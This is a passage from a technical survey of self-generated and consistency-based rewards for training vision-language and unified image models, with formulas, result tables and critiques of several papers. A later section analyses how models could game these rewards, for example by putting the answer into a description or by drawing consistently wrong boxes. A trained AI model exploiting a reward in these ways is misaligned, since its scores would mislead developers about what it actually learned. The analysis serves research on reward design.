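| Heakl and colleagues: VQS | Hand-written question programs and record formats | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method, so it deserves some discount. Even so, as expected from the argument about voting, the three loops that rely on agreement gain less than the two in which something other than a vote determines the answer. VisPlay's double-digit gains also shrink to almost nothing on a base model with reasonable starting scores.

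Label accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. When Heakl and colleagues left the parser untrained, 13.2% of the computed answers were wrong, a much lower error rate than majority voting's, but the solver's score still fell from 59.2 to 58.0. A plausible reason is that a majority label always matches the model's most common answer, so a wrong one mostly reinforces an existing error. A computed label can teach the model a different answer, which introduces a new error if the label is wrong.

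VQS relies on human knowledge of what to ask, in the form of 70 families of templates that people wrote. The gain at 2B grew from 1.9 points with ten families to 3.18 with all 70. When the model wrote the programs itself, only 85.3% of its questions matched what their programs computed, and the solver's score fell by a point. The model still extracts the facts from the images itself. The parser and judge start from the same weights, so the judge might confirm the parser's mistakes. When Heakl and colleagues corrupted 247 facts to test this, the judge rejected 244. In another test, four other models checked the facts that the judge had accepted. At least two of them disputed 26.7% of the arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of the values in charts, but none of the claims that an object was present. A disputed fact may still be true, but if it is false, the program still uses it to compute an answer,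 and the solver trains on that answer.

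## Consistency checks as rewards

Repeated samples often share a misreading because the image and the question stay the same each time. A consistency reward changes one of them, or compares two parts of one output, and checks whether the results fit together as they must. In a mirrored photograph, for instance, the box around a dog has to move from the left side to the right. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$, let $g$ be a change to the input, and let $h$ be the change to the answer that $g$ requires. The reward measures how closely the model satisfies

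$$f(g(x)) = h(f(x)).$$

If $g$ and $h$ change nothing, this reduces to agreement among repeated samples, which is the basis of majority voting. A consistency check can also test whether the answer in a single output follows logically from the reasoning before it.

A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but two wrong answers can still pass. Suppose a model gets 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the correct answer to one question determines the correct answer to another. If its errors on the two are independent, the answers are consistent 58% of the time, and in about 16% of those cases both are wrong. If a single misreading of the image causes both errors, the answers are always consistent and both are wrong 30% of the time, the same error rate as without the check.

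A consistency check is useful only if it can change the model's answer when that answer is wrong. If a model reads a chart's axis marks as 10 apart when they are 5 apart, it will double the difference in sales between two years. Asking how much lower sales were in the earlier year produces the same doubled number, so the wrong answer passes the check. Enlarging the chart might expose the mistake, because the encoder then represents the marks more finely.

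### Between the reasoning and the answer

Training with an answer key can make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers, since only the answer affects the reward. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, measured this on first-person videos of everyday tasks. The model sees the goal and the video so far, and picks the next action from several options. GRPO training on 6,000 such questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on unfamiliar activities from 31.3% to 46.7%, but the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of cases, as judged by GPT-4.1. In one rollout, the reasoning supported moving a ball to the golf tee, but the model's answer was to hit it with the club.

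GRPO-CARE keeps the answer key and adds a bonus for correct rollouts whose reasoning makes the answer likely. A slowly changing copy of the policy, $\pi_\phi$, estimates that likelihood. Every ten training steps, the copy's weights move 0.5% of the way towards the policy's. For a rollout with reasoning $\tau$ and answer $a$, the copy reads the video and question $x$ together with $\tau$, and computes the average probability of the answer's tokens:

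$$p = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \pi_\phi(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i})$$

The method caps $p$ at 0.95 and averages it over the group's correct rollouts. A correct rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 if its $p$ is no more than 0.01 below that average. With four correct rollouts at 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.71 and the first two get the bonus. At least one correct rollout always gets the bonus, even if the reasoning is poor in all of them. The copy also receives the video, so it may assign an answer a high probability without much help from the reasoning.

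| Training | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New activities | Reasoning supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to $p$ | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| Bonus if the copy answers correctly from the reasoning | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

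All three versions with a bonus also drop the KL penalty. That change alone accounted for 4.6 of the 6.7 points that GRPO-CARE gained on new activities, and about half of its gain in consistency. More consistency does not always bring more accuracy. The most consistent version, in which the copy answers again from the reasoning, scored slightly below the run with no bonus on all three tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of sampling a fresh answer.

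The mismatch can also occur when the reasoning is sound but the answer is wrong. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined Video-R1-7B, a model trained with GRPO, on the video test MMVU. In 18.4% of the model's outputs, sound reasoning led to a wrong answer, and in 2.5% flawed reasoning led to a right one. In the first case, GRPO penalizes every token of the sound reasoning.

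ACRE works on multiple-choice questions. After each rollout, it shuffles the options and has the model answer again from the same reasoning. It then adds a consistency term to the ordinary reward for the first answer. The table shows rewards under the weights that worked best, with a correct first answer worth 1 and the small rewards for format and length left out.

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Ordinary reward | Consistency term | Total |
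|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is right both times receives only 0.1 more than one that is right the first time and wrong the second. Most of the term rewards reasoning that leads to the correct option at least once, so a slip in the final answer doesn't cancel the reward for sound reasoning.

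ACRE averaged 63.7% on three video tests, against 61.5% for GRPO trained on the same 9,200 questions. Most of that gain comes from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%, but Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare the weights. Accuracy on VideoMME rose only from 54.2% to 54.5%. On two sets of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 points, which is perhaps the cleaner result.

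After shuffling, the model kept its answer on 74.6% of MMVU questions, up from 49.8%. On another test, TempCompass, the share rose only from 10.4% to 17.3%. The TempCompass figures are probably low because the model's reasoning ends with a letter, such as "the answer is C", and C labels a different option after shuffling. ACRE's second pass generates only a new answer, so it added just 24% to the training time.

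### Between linked questions

Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, change the question and keep the image. They gave GPT-4.1 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, together with their captions and object boxes. For each photograph it wrote two questions whose answers should determine each other, and answered both. One pair asks whether a batter has hit the ball, and whether the ball is flying towards him or away. (The link is looser than "logically equivalent" suggests, since a ball that he missed also flies away once it has passed him.)

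The policy produces eight rollouts for each question. Rollout $i$ for the first question, $o_i^1$, forms a pair with rollout $i$ for the second, $o_i^2$, and its reward is

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{acc}} + \gamma\, c(o_i^1, o_i^2), \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $r_i^{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the answer matches GPT-4.1's. The term $c$ is 1 if both answers in the pair match GPT-4.1's or neither does. When each question has two options, this is a genuine consistency check, because $c$ stays the same if GPT-4.1 got both answers the wrong way round. That is useful here, since Jing and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was often wrong on both questions at once. With more than two possible answers, however, two unrelated mistakes also count as consistent.

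They tested the result on 686 new image and question-pair sets that people had checked, and on V*Bench, a separate test of finding small details in images.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Pairs consistent | Pairs with both right | V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Consistency reward only | 67.1 | 61.7 | 75.5 |
| Both rewards, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 67.4 | 60.3 | 76.3 |
| Both rewards, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 69.3 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
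| Different training questions | 49.9 | 41.7 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's answers | 72.6 | 67.0 | 57.7 |

(The paper prints 41.89 for the untrained model's consistency, but its six category scores average 44.4.)

The consistency reward does surprisingly well without the accuracy reward, though it still uses GPT-4.1's answers to determine which answers belong together. Its contribution is hard to isolate because the run labelled as lacking it only lowers $\gamma$ to 0.3. Changing the training questions lowered the paired-test score far more than changing the rewards did. Some of the gain may also come from format, since the untrained model answered two linked yes-or-no questions consistently less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

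The V*Bench results are a better reason to use reinforcement learning here. Fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's answers scored higher on the paired test but lowered the V*Bench score by almost 7 points, while reinforcement learning with both rewards raised it by almost 16.

### Between an image and its transformed copy

GPT-4.1's part disappears if the image changes in a way that a program can track. In VISE, the method of Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, the model names a prominent object in a photograph and draws a box around it. A program flips the picture, crops it, or slightly rotates, scales and shifts it, and the model draws the box again. The program also works out where the first box should now be. The geometric reward compares this projected box $B_p$ with the new box $B_n$:

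$$R_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\text{GIoU} + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{GIoU} = \frac{|B_p \cap B_n|}{|B_p \cup B_n|} - \frac{|C| - |B_p \cup B_n|}{|C|}$$

Here $C$ is the smallest box that contains both, and the bars denote area. Suppose the picture is 1,000 units wide and the first box runs from 100 to 300. After a horizontal flip, the box should run from 700 to 900. A model that draws it there, at the same height, earns 1, while a model that leaves it at 100 to 300 earns 0.25.

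A box around the whole picture also passes the flip check perfectly, so Venkatraman and colleagues add a second reward. The program blurs everything inside the first box, and the model judges whether the object is visible before and after the blurring. The reward is 1 if the object is visible only before the blurring, and 0 otherwise. Each of the two rewards counts for half of the total.

Blurring detects a box that misses the object, because the object stays visible. It doesn't reliably detect a box that is far too large, because blurring the whole picture can also hide the object. The reward doesn't penalize box size, but VISE does penalize drift from the original model, which may keep the boxes reasonable.

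Training used 4,000 unlabelled COCO photographs and a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. The clearest effect was on captions. Qwen3-VL-2B's COCO score on CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with human-written captions, rose from 21.54 to 38.39. CIDEr is sensitive to a caption's length and style, and METEOR, another measure of overlap, rose only from 26.31 to 27.42. But the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture also fell by 5.0 points, so the change was not just in style. For the 8B and 32B models, that share fell by less than half a point.

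In Heakl and colleagues' comparison over ten benchmarks, VISE gained 1.01 points at 2B, 1.04 at 4B and 0.66 at 8B, more than any of the loops that reward agreement among samples. The comparison is not fully independent, because at 4B and 8B seven of VISE's ten scores match those in its own paper to the hundredth. The other three benchmarks (LogicVista, MMStar and SEEDBench) were new, and VISE lowered scores on all three at both sizes, by 0.66 to 2.12 points. LogicVista and MMStar contain many questions that require combining several facts, and steadier boxes may not help much with those.

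Asking the model to identify the transformation itself turns this kind of check into an ordinary verifiable reward. In *SSL4RL*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rotate a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and ask the model for the angle. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the angle the program used. The model has no influence on that angle, so the reward isn't self-generated, although it needs no human labels. In VISE, by contrast, the program applies a known transformation to the model's own first box, so a wrong first box produces a wrong target.

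Guo and colleagues tried three more tasks of this kind. The model had to put the shuffled quarters of an image in order, identify which quarter a patch came from, or determine whether two altered views came from the same photograph. The table gives average accuracy on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Training task | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.99 | 86.37 |
| Rotation | 80.38 | 87.50 |
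| Position of a patch | 80.08 | 86.25 |
| Shuffled quarters | 77.82 | 87.73 |
| Same photograph or not | 69.27 | 86.25 |

A reliable target is evidently not enough to make a task useful. Comparing two views lowered the 3B model's score until Guo and colleagues altered the views more strongly, which brought it to 77.89. Finer rotations, in 45-degree steps, made the rotation task less useful. Guo and colleagues conclude that a task's difficulty has to suit the model, and that these tasks are mostly too easy at 7B. That explanation is incomplete, because harder 5×5 grid puzzles did not noticeably help the 7B model either.

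The 3B gains should also be discounted somewhat. The training images came from MMBench itself, though without its questions. Much of the improvement was on questions about relations, where the score rose from 41.54 to 80.54 with the rotation task. Even the task that lowered the overall score raised this category to 73.42. The untrained model seems to have been losing points there for a reason that almost any training fixes, such as the format of its answers.

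### Between the image and its description

Boxes and angles cover only part of what a model sees. A written description can cover more, and Vision-SR1, in which Li and colleagues have the model answer again from its own description, rewards descriptions that are good enough to replace the image. The first pass takes the image and the question $q$ and produces a description $c$, reasoning and an answer $a$. The second takes only $q$ and $c$ and produces a new answer $\hat{a}$. With $a^*$ as the reference answer, the two rewards are

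$$r_{\text{ans}} = \mathbf{1}[a = a^*] + \alpha f, \qquad r_{\text{vis}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} = a^*] + \alpha f,$$

where $f$ rewards the required format and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Vision-SR1 normalizes these two rewards separately, so every rollout gets two advantages. Adding the rewards together would obscure how much each one contributed to a rollout's advantage. The following example uses a group of four rollouts, all with the correct format.

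| Answer right | Description sufficient | Advantage from the sum | Answer advantage | Description advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| No | No | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

The two middle rollouts provide no training signal when the rewards are summed, but separate advantages allow training to encourage a good answer while discouraging the poor description that came with it.

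Li and colleagues are inconsistent about which tokens receive which advantage. They apply the description advantage to the tokens of the second pass in one passage and to the answer tokens in another, and in their theoretical argument they assume that it reaches the description. The model writes the description in the first pass, so if the advantage applied only to the second pass, training would teach the model to answer from descriptions without directly crediting the description.

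Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at an average of 41.5 across seven benchmarks. GRPO that rewarded only the answer raised it to 50.7, and training on the same 47,000 labelled questions with the self-reward added raised it to 52.2, so most of the improvement came from the answer reward. The self-reward added 1.7 points for the 3B version and 3.5 for MiMo-VL-7B. The second pass makes training about 24% longer (13 hours against 10.5), though Li and colleagues also put the overhead at 10 to 15%.

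The paper introduced the language shortcut rate to test whether the model relied on the image. This rate is the share of all test questions that the model answers correctly even though Gemini-2.5-flash, an outside judge, cannot reach the right answer from the description. The printed averages are better with the self-reward at both model sizes, but they do not match the averages of the seven benchmark columns beside them.

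| Model | Printed average | Average of the columns |
|---|---|---|
| 3B with self-reward | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 3B without | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 7B with self-reward | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 7B without | 10.1 | 8.7 |

For the 7B model, the self-reward lowered the rate on three benchmarks, raised it on three and left one unchanged. Accuracy improved modestly, but there is little evidence that the gain came from fewer shortcuts.

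Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, score the written account directly instead of answering from it. Their method, SR-MCR, computes five scores for each output, scales them to between 0 and 1, and takes an average that gives more weight to more reliable scores, such as those that vary less. Although the method is called "self-rewarded", outside models do most of the scoring.

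| Score | How SR-MCR computes it | 7B average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Compares sentence vectors of the reasoning and the answer | 80.5 |
| Shared wording | Measures word overlap between the reasoning and the answer | 80.9 |
| No repetition | Counts repeated word pairs | 80.2 |
| Visual grounding | Matches things the text mentions to regions of the image | 78.5 |
| Step coherence | Checks whether each step follows from the one before | 78.1 |

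The last two scores matter most. For $M$ mentions $m_j$ and image regions $r_i$ from an object detector, the grounding score is

$$s_{\text{vis}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i \cos\big(\text{CLIP}(r_i), \text{CLIP}(m_j)\big).$$

To measure step coherence, SR-MCR uses a separate language model to estimate the probability that each step implies the next and the probability that the two do not contradict each other. The lower probability is the pair's score, and SR-MCR averages these scores over all pairs of neighbouring steps.

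SR-MCR multiplies the result by $\sigma(5(\ell - 0.1))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\ell$ is the output's average negative log-probability per token. A more confident output therefore gets a lower reward, the reverse of a confidence reward. The factor cannot fall below 0.38, its value at complete certainty, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as close to zero for overconfident outputs. Removing it still lowered the 7B model's score by 1.8 points, and replacing SR-MCR's training algorithm with PPO and a value critic lowered it by 2.3.

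With the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six benchmarks rose from 74.8 to 81.4. Its score on MMMU, a college-level test, rose from 50.3 to 67.6, a large gain for a reward that never checks whether an answer is true. There was no matched run with an answer key, so the result can't be compared with Vision-SR1's 1.5 points. Starting scores also differ a lot between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues report 71.2 on V*Bench for the untrained 3B model, 7 points above the figure from Jing and colleagues.

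### False accounts and descriptions that give the answer away

The rewards treat a consistent but false account quite differently from a description that states the answer without describing anything.

| Method | Consistent but false account | Account that simply states the answer | Labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: GRPO-CARE | No bonus if the answer is wrong | Likely bonus if the answer is right | Reference answers |
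| Huang and colleagues: ACRE | 0.3 | Survives shuffling if it names the option, not if it names the letter | Reference answers |
| Jing and colleagues: linked questions | 0.5 | Not applicable, since only answers count | GPT-4.1's answers |
| Venkatraman and colleagues: VISE | Up to the full reward | Not applicable | None |
| Guo and colleagues: rotation | 0 | Not applicable | None; the program knows the angle |
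| Li and colleagues: Vision-SR1 | 0 if it leads to a wrong answer | Full reward if the answer is right | Reference answers |
| Zhang and colleagues: SR-MCR | Can be high | High on two of the five scores | Described as none |

ACRE's reward of 0.3 for repeating a wrong answer is small next to the 2 for a fully correct rollout, but it can affect training just as strongly because GRPO compares rollouts only within a group. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong both times, with four repeating the same wrong option and four switching. The first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as large as the gap between right and wrong in an evenly divided group. Plain GRPO would have learned nothing from this question, but ACRE trains the model to repeat its wrong answers. Even so, lowering the 0.3 to 0 reduced accuracy on MMVU from 65.6% to 64.3%, so learning to stick to an answer may help on other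 questions.

For linked questions with two options each, let $p$ be the probability that the paired rollout is right. Under the consistency reward alone, a right answer receives $p$ on average and a wrong one $1 - p$, so training favours right answers only if $p$ is above one half. With the accuracy reward added, a right answer receives $1 - \gamma + 2\gamma p$ more than a wrong one, which is positive for every $p$ if $\gamma$ is below 1, provided that GPT-4.1's answers are correct. In the experiment, training on consistency alone cut the share of pairs with both answers wrong from 11.2% to 5.4%, so the model was presumably right more often than wrong on most of the questions.

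VISE has no such anchor. A model that mistakes a cat for a dog can still get the maximum value of both rewards if it names a dog as the object to find, consistently draws a box around the cat, and outputs that the dog is gone when the program blurs the box.

The natural way to exploit Vision-SR1 is to state the answer in the description. If the description reads "sales rose by 30", the second pass can copy the number, and the description earns full reward without mentioning a bar or an axis. The description reward then duplicates the answer reward. The language shortcut rate would not detect this either, because Gemini can also copy the number. False descriptions can also earn the reward if the question is coarse. For example, a description of five dogs and two cats gives the right answer to whether there are more dogs than cats, even if the picture shows three dogs and one cat.

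In SR-MCR, reasoning that only restates the answer gets the highest scores for meaning and shared wording. Those two scores may also depend on labels. Zhang and colleagues call the method label-free, but write that it uses only the other three scores when there are no reference answers.

Vision-SR1 could do without labels by rewarding a match between its two answers instead of a match with the reference, but it would then also reward errors that both answers share. On the chart with the misread axis, the description would give the doubled values, both passes would answer 60 instead of 30, and the reward would be 1.

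## Image generators scored by their own image understanding

A unified multimodal model asked to draw a cat to the left of a dog may put the cat on the right, yet correctly answer that the cat is on the right when shown the picture. When a model understands images better than it generates them, its understanding can supply a reward for its generation. The model has to recover the prompt from its own image, much as the model in Vision-SR1 had to recover an answer from its own description of an image.

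*GIR-Bench* (2025), a test of image generation that requires reasoning, attributes the gap partly to training that favours visual quality over logical accuracy. Another suggested cause is the narrow connection between the language model and the image generator in designs such as BAGEL. The language model may identify the object the prompt calls for, but the generator doesn't receive or follow the result.

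### The likelihood of the prompt given the image

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, score each task by the likelihood of the reverse task. Their method is SUDER, earlier called DSR. For an image $y$ generated from a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens, and for a description $c$ of an image $v$ with $M$ image tokens, the rewards are

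$$r_{\text{gen}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid y, x_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{und}}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta(v_m \mid c, v_{<m}).$$

The model computes $r_{\text{gen}}$ without generating new text, because a single pass over the image and the prompt gives the probability of every prompt token.

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B on 5,600 prompts and a separate set of unlabelled images. They sampled eight outputs from the model for each input and trained it on the best and worst using SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. On T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of attributes and relations, the average rose 11.68 points (written as "11.68%" in the paper), from 39.0 to 50.7. Texture and shape each gained more than 20 points, while spatial relations gained only 5. The training prompts came from the same benchmark's training set, so GenEval is a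 better test of transfer. It uses object detectors to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and the model's score on it rose from 79 to 84.

Gains in the other direction were smaller. Understanding improved from 74.0 to 81.5 on LLaVA-Bench and from 37.0 to 38.9 on HallusionBench, but hardly changed on four other tests. Training on descriptions alone also damaged generation, lowering the colour score on T2I-CompBench from 64.3 to 53.1. Improving one ability evidently doesn't automatically improve the other, although training both together avoided the damage to generation.

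*Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same score for images but studies more carefully which model should compute it. SpectraReward computes the likelihood with any pretrained vision-language model, while Self-SpectraReward uses the policy's own understanding side. The main experiments trained BAGEL with AWM, an algorithm for diffusion models, and compared 16 images for each prompt. The table includes TIIF-Bench, which tests how well models follow short and long instructions.

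| Reward for training BAGEL | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Prompt likelihood from BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| Prompt likelihood from Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Prompt likelihood from Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Prompt likelihood from Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Separate questions to an external model | 88.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
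| Probability of "yes" to whether the image shows the prompt | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Written score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |

The row with separate questions uses the reward from *AlphaGRPO* (2026), where an open vision-language model splits the request into small checkable questions. Self-SpectraReward beats AlphaGRPO's published GenEval score of 85.0 by 4.5 points, but the difference falls to 1.5 points when both rewards are used with the same training algorithm, AWM. Huang and colleagues also tested two reward models trained on human preferences, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, and both left GenEval slightly below the untrained score. Those runs used AlphaGRPO's algorithm, so they aren't a fair comparison with Self-SpectraReward either.

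BAGEL's own scores work as well as those of much larger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the understanding side is better suited to the generator's images because the two share a tokenizer, a vision encoder and training data. A test on OmniGen2 supports this. Scores from its own 3B understanding side raised the average of four benchmarks from 79.7 to 84.9, while scores from the external 30B model raised it to 83.7.

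By default, BAGEL's understanding side receives image features from the generator's own encoder in addition to its usual ones. In an ablation that removes the generator's features, the GenEval score falls from 89.5 to 87.8, the same as with Qwen3-VL-8B as the scorer. Much of BAGEL's advantage as its own scorer on GenEval may therefore come from access to these features.

GvU, from Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

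$$r_{\text{GvU}}(y) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(x_t \mid y, x_{<t})\Big)^{1/T} = \exp\big(r_{\text{gen}}(y)\big)$$

The reward that Pan and colleagues call token-level is a single number per image, calculated token by token. GRPO then assigns one advantage to the whole image, so the training signal doesn't identify which part of the picture made a word unlikely.

Some prompts are easier to predict than others, whatever the image shows. This doesn't matter within a group because all the images share one prompt. Subtracting the text-only log-likelihood $\log p(x)$ would shift every log reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that shift. In GvU's version, the prompt's predictability scales the rewards instead, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that scaling.

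Pan and colleagues trained X-Omni with GRPO on 50,000 prompts, without images or an external judge. Its score rose from 68 to 81 on GenEval and from 84.1 to 85.7 on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts. On GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with three or more objects, they report a relative improvement of 43.3%, from 0.282 to 0.404, or 12.2 points on a scale of 100. The final score is doubtful because the seven category scores average 0.432, which would make the gain 15.0 points. The score for plain counting fell from 0.50 to 0.40. The category scores are multiples of 0.025, which suggests 40 prompts per category, so that drop amounts to four images.

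### Two red cups left of a blue plate

Suppose the prompt is "two red cups left of a blue plate" and the model produces four images. One is correct, one has three cups, one has the cups to the right of the plate, and one is correct except that the cups look somewhat like bowls. Treat each word as a token, and suppose the understanding side gives the eight words these probabilities for the correct image: 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean log-likelihood is −0.57.

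A third cup in the image makes "two" much less likely, say 0.05 instead of 0.5. The other words keep their probabilities, so the mean log-probability falls to −0.85 and the reward on GvU's scale falls from 0.57 to 0.43. A question-answering reward might use separate questions for whether there are exactly two cups, whether they are red, whether they are left of the plate and whether the plate is blue. The three-cup image passes three of the four and earns 0.75.

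| Image | Assumed change | Mean log-likelihood | Advantage | Questions passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | −0.57 | +1.15 | 4 of 4 | +1 |
| Three cups | "two" from 0.5 to 0.05 | −0.85 | −1.60 | 3 of 4 | −1 |
| Cups on the right | "left" from 0.2 to 0.1 | −0.65 | +0.32 | 3 of 4 | −1 |
| Cups like bowls | "cups" from 0.7 to 0.3 | −0.67 | +0.14 | 4 of 4 | +1 |

Both methods penalize the third cup, but prompt likelihood gives the image with the cups on the wrong side a positive advantage and ranks it above the one with oddly shaped cups. Its penalties depend on how strongly the image affects each word's probability, and a model that can't reliably tell left from right barely changes its probability for "left". Scoring with questions weights the requirements more evenly, but a judge asked whether there are "two cups" rather than "exactly two cups" may reasonably answer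 yes for three. If the understanding side miscounts three cups as two, the image gets full marks under either method.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar case using prompts for two cats and images that showed two or five. The five-cat images mainly lowered the likelihood of the word "Two", as the example assumes, but the test used only four pairs of images. Pan and colleagues removed words for number, colour and position from the prompt and found that the reward fell. This is weaker evidence because each shortened prompt is a different text, so differences in how predictable the texts are also affect the comparison.

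In a long prompt, small changes in the likelihood of many other words can hide one wrong detail. Huang and colleagues tried normalizing each token's score before averaging, which raised the score on TIIF's long prompts from 84.3 to 85.1 but lowered GenEval from 89.5 to 88.4. Other ways of normalizing did no better overall, so they kept the simple average.

### Scores for the whole image and its parts

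In *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the model's understanding side writes scores for generated images, some of them for particular regions. The model first generates images from a list of prompts. For Bagel, an external segmentation program proposes boxes around objects. A frozen copy of the understanding side identifies what is in each box and scores its relevance and visual quality from −1 to 1. It also scores the overall layout, and the method rescales that score to between 0 and 1.

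The method then fine-tunes the generator on its own images, with a weight for each region. Let $R$ be the regional score, $\alpha$ the layout score and $e$ the generator's error in reproducing its earlier image at a given point. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha R\, e^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha R + \lambda)\,e^2\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

With a perfect layout, the generator learns to reproduce a region that scores 1, which gets a weight of 1.5, and to move away from a region that scores −1, which gets −0.5. With the worst possible layout, $\alpha$ is 0 and every region gets 0.5, so training still pulls the generator towards a badly composed image, though less strongly than towards a good one.

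The abstract reports a gain on T2I-CompBench from 82.18 to 88.37, but only the second score comes from a mode in which Bagel reasons before drawing. Within each mode, the score rose from 82.18 to 86.55 without reasoning and from 84.46 to 88.37 with it. BLIP3-o gained 1.1 points. A large Qwen model assigned these scores, so they are not comparable with SUDER's results on the same benchmark. On the traditional automatic measures, Bagel without reasoning gained 2.5 points on average instead of 4.4. Jin and colleagues consider those measures less able to handle complex prompts, which is plausible, but the smaller gain is a useful check on the model-judged one.

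In the mode with reasoning, replacing Bagel's own scores with those of external models lowered the final result. Self-scoring reached 88.37, compared with 88.01 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 87.52 for the 7B version and 85.15 for UnifiedReward. Leaving out the layout score lowered the result with the 32B version by 2.5 points, so the design of the reward mattered more than the choice between Bagel and the two Qwen models. In a separate comparison with the final evaluator, Bagel's scores correlated at 0.58 and the external model's at 0.43.

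Some of the improvement comes from fine-tuning without a reward. On T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts require reasoning, fine-tuning Bagel on its own images without reward scores raised the result from 43.82 to 45.37. SRUM, which uses the reward scores, reached 46.75, so they account for about half of the gain.

### Questions whose answers come from the prompt

*UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025) builds its training questions from templates. A program turns "three vases" into the prompt "a photo of three vases", the question "How many items in this image?" and the reference answer "three vases". The model draws the image and then answers the question about it. The reward counts how many of the required words, here "three" and "vase", appear in that answer.

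The reference answer comes from the template, so the model can't change what counts as correct. But that answer describes the prompt, and only the model's own reading of the image checks whether the two match. If the prompt calls for three vases and the model draws four but counts three, it earns the full reward. It earns less if it draws the image correctly but misreads it.

UniRL also trains the model's image understanding, so when a generated image is wrong, training rewards an answer that matches the prompt and contradicts the image. This may be why Janus got worse at counting objects in another model's images, with accuracy falling from 92% to 83%. Janus drew the right number of objects only 29% of the time before training and 27% afterwards, so many of its counting images probably had the wrong reference answer. Its overall understanding still rose from 84% to 88%, mostly through better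 answers about positions and colours.

Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers improved Show-o's image generation more than GRPO did, but reduced its accuracy at naming the single object in an image from 99% to 8%. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since the test used objects that were not in the training data.

SRUM avoids this risk by freezing the judge. In SUDER and GvU, the weights that score the images can change during training. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a later method, MATE, in which each side of the model produces difficult inputs for the other, but two fixed functions do the scoring.

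All five methods have results on GenEval. For SRUM, the table averages the six category scores.

| Method | Base model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: SUDER | Janus-Pro-7B | SimPO | 79 | 84 |
| Huang and colleagues: Self-SpectraReward | BAGEL | AWM | 84.0 | 89.5 |
| Pan and colleagues: GvU | X-Omni | GRPO | 68 | 81 |
| Jin and colleagues: SRUM | Bagel | Weighted fine-tuning | 84.7 | 85.3 |
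| Mao and colleagues: UniRL | Show-o | Fine-tuning on reference answers | 60 | 77 |
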